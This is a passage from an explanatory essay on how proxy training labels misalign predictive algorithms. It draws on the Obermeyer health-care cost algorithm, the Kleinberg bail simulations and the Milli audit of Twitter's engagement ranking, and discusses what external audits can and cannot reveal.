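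Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the same data and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This result comes from a trial on the manufacturer's data, and the researchers described using improved labels in the product as a future goal.

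The paper does not name the algorithm, but New York's regulators identified it as UnitedHealth's Impact Pro. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, the state's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019 as the first step in an investigation. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes the letter, which asked the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that the researchers offered free help to other organisations that wanted to remove bias from health-care algorithms.

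This repair put more of the designer's objective into training. That is consistent with Gans's separation theorem, which concerns how to account for some errors being worse than others when the model predicts the outcome on which the designer's utility depends. The cost model predicted a different outcome, and even perfect predictions of cost would have left out some of the sickest patients.

The new labels are still proxies. The programme does most good if it enrols the patients whom extra care would help most, and health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest need. A patient with six chronic conditions may benefit less than one with three if doctors already manage all six well. To test the assumption, a hospital would need to compare how similar patients fare with and without the programme.

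### Better predictions of a worse target

When the label is a biased proxy, extra information can make a model's decisions worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the health-care case to examine which features a designer should include. As a general rule, it recommends leaving out a feature that, given the other features, is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions.

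Suppose each diagnosed condition adds $1,000 to a patient's annual costs. Patients with poor access to care cost $2,000 less than others with the same diagnoses, but each has one additional, undiagnosed condition. Half of the patients with any given number of diagnoses have poor access. Anna has five diagnoses and poor access, so she has six conditions. Beth has four diagnoses and good access, so she has four.

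| Information the model uses | Predicted cost for Anna | Predicted cost for Beth | Patient ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | $4,000 | $3,000 | Anna |
| Diagnoses and access to care | $3,000 | $4,000 | Beth |

Adding access as a feature makes both cost predictions exactly right but ranks the healthier patient first. An engineer who monitored only the test loss would keep the feature. If she changed the label to the true number of conditions, the feature would help, because it would raise Anna's predicted need.

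### Bail and omitted payoffs

The cost label mismeasured the programme's goal, but a label can also measure one goal accurately and leave out others. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues examined this problem in bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial. They trained their own algorithm on past cases from New York City and simulated the results of letting it decide, rather than auditing a system in use.

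The algorithm predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released, the only risk New York law told judges to consider. In one simulation, releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. Alternatively, the court could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The paper uses "crime" to mean these failures, so its headline figures cover only missed court appearances.

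A judge may have wider aims than the law lists. Suppose she fears that a man will attack someone, so she jails him even though he would certainly come to court. The algorithm would release him and jail a shoplifter who tends to miss court dates. Fewer defendants would miss court, but the judge would consider the result worse. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. It arises when a researcher evaluates decisions only by the outcome the algorithm predicts, while the decision maker also values other things.

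Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the algorithm's training target left out things judges care about by measuring outcomes it had not been trained to predict. The algorithm's choices would also have reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. The target may also have left out racial equity, because a judge might accept more missed court dates to avoid jailing a larger share of Black and Hispanic defendants. Even if release rates had to be equal for all races, missed court dates would still have fallen by about 23 percent.

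These tests cover only the aims recorded in the data. If judges released some defendants to let them keep a job or care for a child, the simulation counts a missed court date but not the benefit to the family. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions and found that following its predictions would have led to fewer failures than the judges' actual decisions. If the judges consistently took jobs or children into account, that should influence the model's predictions too, to the extent that the case records reflect it. The model's better results therefore suggest that some of the judges' departures from its predictions came from inconsistency rather than a wider aim.

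The study's second difficulty was that nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have come to court. Judges may have jailed some of them for reasons missing from the records, such as their behaviour at the hearing. A jailed defendant might then be riskier than a released one with the same record, and an algorithm trained only on released defendants would underestimate his risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 16 fail to appear. The algorithm takes the lenient judge's 90 and picks the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If 8 of those 10 failed to appear, jailing them would have left 12 failures among 80 released defendants, compared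 with the strict judge's 16. This comparison requires no guesses about outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90 and the court recorded whether each appeared.

The method can test only decisions to jail more people than a lenient judge did. It cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judge had jailed. The simulations behind the main figures include such releases and estimate the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records.

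### Engagement and users' stated preferences

A bail algorithm is meant to serve the court's aims, even if the court never states them all. On social media, the company that designs the ranking algorithm and the people who read the posts may want different things. The company usually ranks posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, reposts and time spent looking. A click is easy to record and may mean that a user values a post, but she may also click because it makes her angry.

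*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, conducted before the company became X. In April 2023, the algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and a separate query collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

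Each participant then rated the tweets from both timelines, mixed together in random order. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also said how it made them feel about people on the other side.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations of the ratings for the recent tweets.

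| Rating | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other political side | −0.17 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological timeline did. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm catered to what users did but not to what they said they wanted, particularly in politics.

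The evidence for a gap is strong only for political tweets. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. The audit measured stated preferences but did not compare them with predicted engagement tweet by tweet, and the evidence on engagement comes from Twitter's separate experiments. A designer therefore can't use the audit to work out how much engagement she would lose by showing users more of what they say they want.

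In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets that user rated highest of the roughly 20 in the survey. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the algorithm's selection. Because the timeline was built from existing ratings, the analysis does not show how well a model could predict users' preferences for tweets they had not yet rated. Platforms rarely collect such ratings, and engagement remains the main signal available to them. Researchers have proposed ways to combine the two, for instance by using passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts stated preferences.

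Participants answered questions about every tweet, but ordinary users can scroll past most of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The audit compared timelines at one point in time, so it did not measure whether the effects on readers' attitudes last.

### Whose utility counts

Whether Twitter's algorithm was externally aligned depends on what the company wanted. If it wanted people to spend more time on the platform, its own experiments suggest that the algorithm worked better than a chronological timeline. If it wanted to show people political tweets they valued, the algorithm did worse than a chronological timeline, according to the audit. Neither result shows that the algorithm was the best possible for any purpose. The two aims may also converge over time, since users who dislike what they see may eventually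 leave.

Serving users' stated preferences could still harm other people. Milli and colleagues' third timeline was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility towards political opponents, they greatly reduced such hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. That rule adds a social aim in post-processing, which someone has to decide to include.

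Obermeyer and colleagues consider cost a partly reasonable label for the health-care algorithm, because the programme was meant to save money as well as improve care. An insurer that wanted only to identify its most expensive patients would have had little reason to object to the predictions. But the algorithm's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, and it failed by that standard. Predicting high costs also differs from predicting savings. Obermeyer and colleagues report that such programmes do not reduce total costs, though they can prevent some emergencies.

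### What audits can observe

An audit can measure how a system's choices affect people, but it may not reveal why the system makes them. The low scores given to sick patients could have come from a model that was trained to predict need and learned badly, or from one that learned to predict cost well. Obermeyer and colleagues could tell these explanations apart because they knew the algorithm's target and could check its predictions against both cost and health. They warn that without the training data, the objective and the prediction method, "we can only guess as to the actual mechanisms". Milli and colleagues worked from outside the company and saw only the tweets that the algorithm selected.

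Neither audit compared the deployed model's training loss with the lowest loss that similar training could have reached. Internal alignment can therefore only be inferred, though both audits can provide evidence about external alignment. The health-care algorithm was calibrated on cost, which makes the inference plausible but does not prove it, since an uninformative model can also be calibrated. The evidence for Twitter is less direct, because more time on the platform does not show how accurately the algorithm predicted replies or reposts.

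*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable and well-measured label, even though it was the wrong target. Auditors need a separate measure of what the designer values, collected for people the system rejected as well as those it selected.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method called AEquity on a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race and equal to 3 percent of the available data. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels, and reports that even small samples are enough to identify the least biased one. Designers may therefore not need these labels for every patient. The method chooses among labels already collected, so it can't reveal that all of them omit something the designer values.

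A deployed system can also change the outcomes that auditors measure. A care programme may improve the health of the patients an algorithm selects, which would make its scores look less accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind. On Twitter, people may follow accounts that the algorithm shows them and write more of the posts that it promotes. Both habits would also change the chronological timeline, so comparing it with the algorithmic timeline could underestimate the algorithm's total effect.
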